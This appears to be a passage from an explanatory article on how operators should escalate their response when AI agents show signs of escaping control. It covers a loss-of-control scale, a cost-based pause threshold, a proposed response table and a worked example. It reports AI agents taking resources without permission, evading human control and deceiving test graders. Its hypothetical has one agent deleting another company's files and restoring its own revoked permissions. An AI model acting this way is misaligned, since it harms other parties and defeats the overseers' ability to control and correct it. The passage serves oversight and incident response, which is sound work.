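The Institute for Security and Technology's scale describes how far AI systems in general have slipped out of control:

- Level 0: no indications anywhere
- Level 1: indications only in research or controlled tests
- Level 2: isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator
- Level 3: several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern
- Level 4: widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm
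- Level 5: failed control, ineffective correction and large-scale harm

The summer's events arguably had some features of level 4. OpenAI's agents acquired resources without permission and coordinated in ways that got round human control. OpenAI also found that the models sometimes tried to deceive the programs grading their tests. If the world is already near the top of the scale, the next alert will hardly change the level. The scale may help a minister decide how much attention AI deserves, but it is less useful to an engineer deciding how to respond to a particular alert.

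Idowu and colleagues suggest matching the response to the strength of the evidence, starting with closer scrutiny, then moving to audits and restricted communication, and finally to sanctions. OpenAI has a new, more specific rule for its own tests. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the test behind the port sweep would probably have stopped on 27 June. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

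The rule makes sense because a pause is cheap and reversible. In general, if p is the probability that a conflict is real, an operator should act when:

p > F / (F + D)

An operator should act when the probability of conflict exceeds F/(F + D), where F is the cost of acting if there is no conflict and D is the cost of waiting if there is one. If pausing an agent needlessly costs $50,000 and letting a real conflict continue costs $1 million, the operator should pause the agent at any probability above about 5%. If a false public accusation would cost another company $50 million and delaying a true one would cost $5 million, the operator should make the accusation only above about 91%, so the same evidence can justify a pause without justifying an accusation.

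The following levels, which are a suggestion rather than an existing standard, apply this reasoning to a single alert:

| Level | What the operator knows | What the operator does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | An indicator has left its baseline | Saves the logs where no agent can alter them and looks for ordinary causes | The engineer on duty |
| Pause | A quick check has found no ordinary cause | Pauses its own agent and blocks the suspicious connection | The engineer on duty |
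| Ask | The actions came from an identifiable outside system | Calls the other operator and compares times, accounts and credentials | The security team |
| Report | Conflict is more likely than not | Asks the other operator to pause too, and tells regulators and anyone affected | Senior managers |
| Publish | Independent investigators have confirmed a conflict | Publishes the finding with the evidence | The investigators, after hearing both companies |

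### One alert, step by step

Suppose company A's AI agent handles customers' orders. At 14:00, a monitor reports that the agent's account has lost its permissions three times in an hour, when it normally loses them about once a month. Each loss came within a minute of a connection from company B's machines. Because most such alerts are false, the engineer on duty puts the probability of a hidden conflict at 2%. She saves the logs and checks for power cuts, recent updates and scheduled clean-ups.

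By 14:30, she has found no ordinary cause. If such a quick check would miss an ordinary cause one time in four, and would always find nothing if there were a conflict, the probability of a conflict rises to about 8%. That is above the 5% threshold, so she pauses the agent and blocks the connection. If she only paused the agent, B's system could do more damage while A's was idle.

At 14:40, A's security team calls B. It gives the times and account names and asks whether the connections are B's, without mentioning an attack. B's staff find that the connections came from an AI agent that nobody had told to touch A's accounts. If this finding is 20 times as likely in a conflict as in an ordinary failure, the probability of a conflict is now about 62%. B pauses its agent too, and the companies privately tell their cloud provider and the regulator.

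By 16:00, the companies have read both agents' logs. B's agent had logged that an unknown program kept filling a folder it needed, and had removed that program's permissions. The program was A's agent, which had been deleting B's files to make room for its own and had restored its own permissions each time they were removed. No person had ordered any of this, so the case meets all four criteria in the test for hidden conflict. The companies correct the agents' instructions and pass the logs to independent investigators, who decide whether to publish.

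After the call, B's staff might instead have found a scheduled program that removes old accounts, working from an outdated list that included A's. The false alarm would then have meant some delayed orders and a phone call for A. If A had publicly accused B at 14:30, B might have lost customers before anyone found the list.

Waiting for certainty would also have been risky. Many of the fights in Anthropic's sabotage experiment ended within two hours, so by evening the agents might have done the damage and deleted the evidence.

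Pausing A's own agent first also discourages false reports, because A can't stop a rival's system without stopping its own. This safeguard is weak if A has much less to lose than B, and it wouldn't stop a third system from framing both.

Some agents can't safely stop. If A's agent controlled the cooling of a chemical plant, a needless pause could cost far more than $50,000, so the threshold would rise. The operator would need a simpler control program or trained staff ready to take over, and would have to practise the handover before any alert came.
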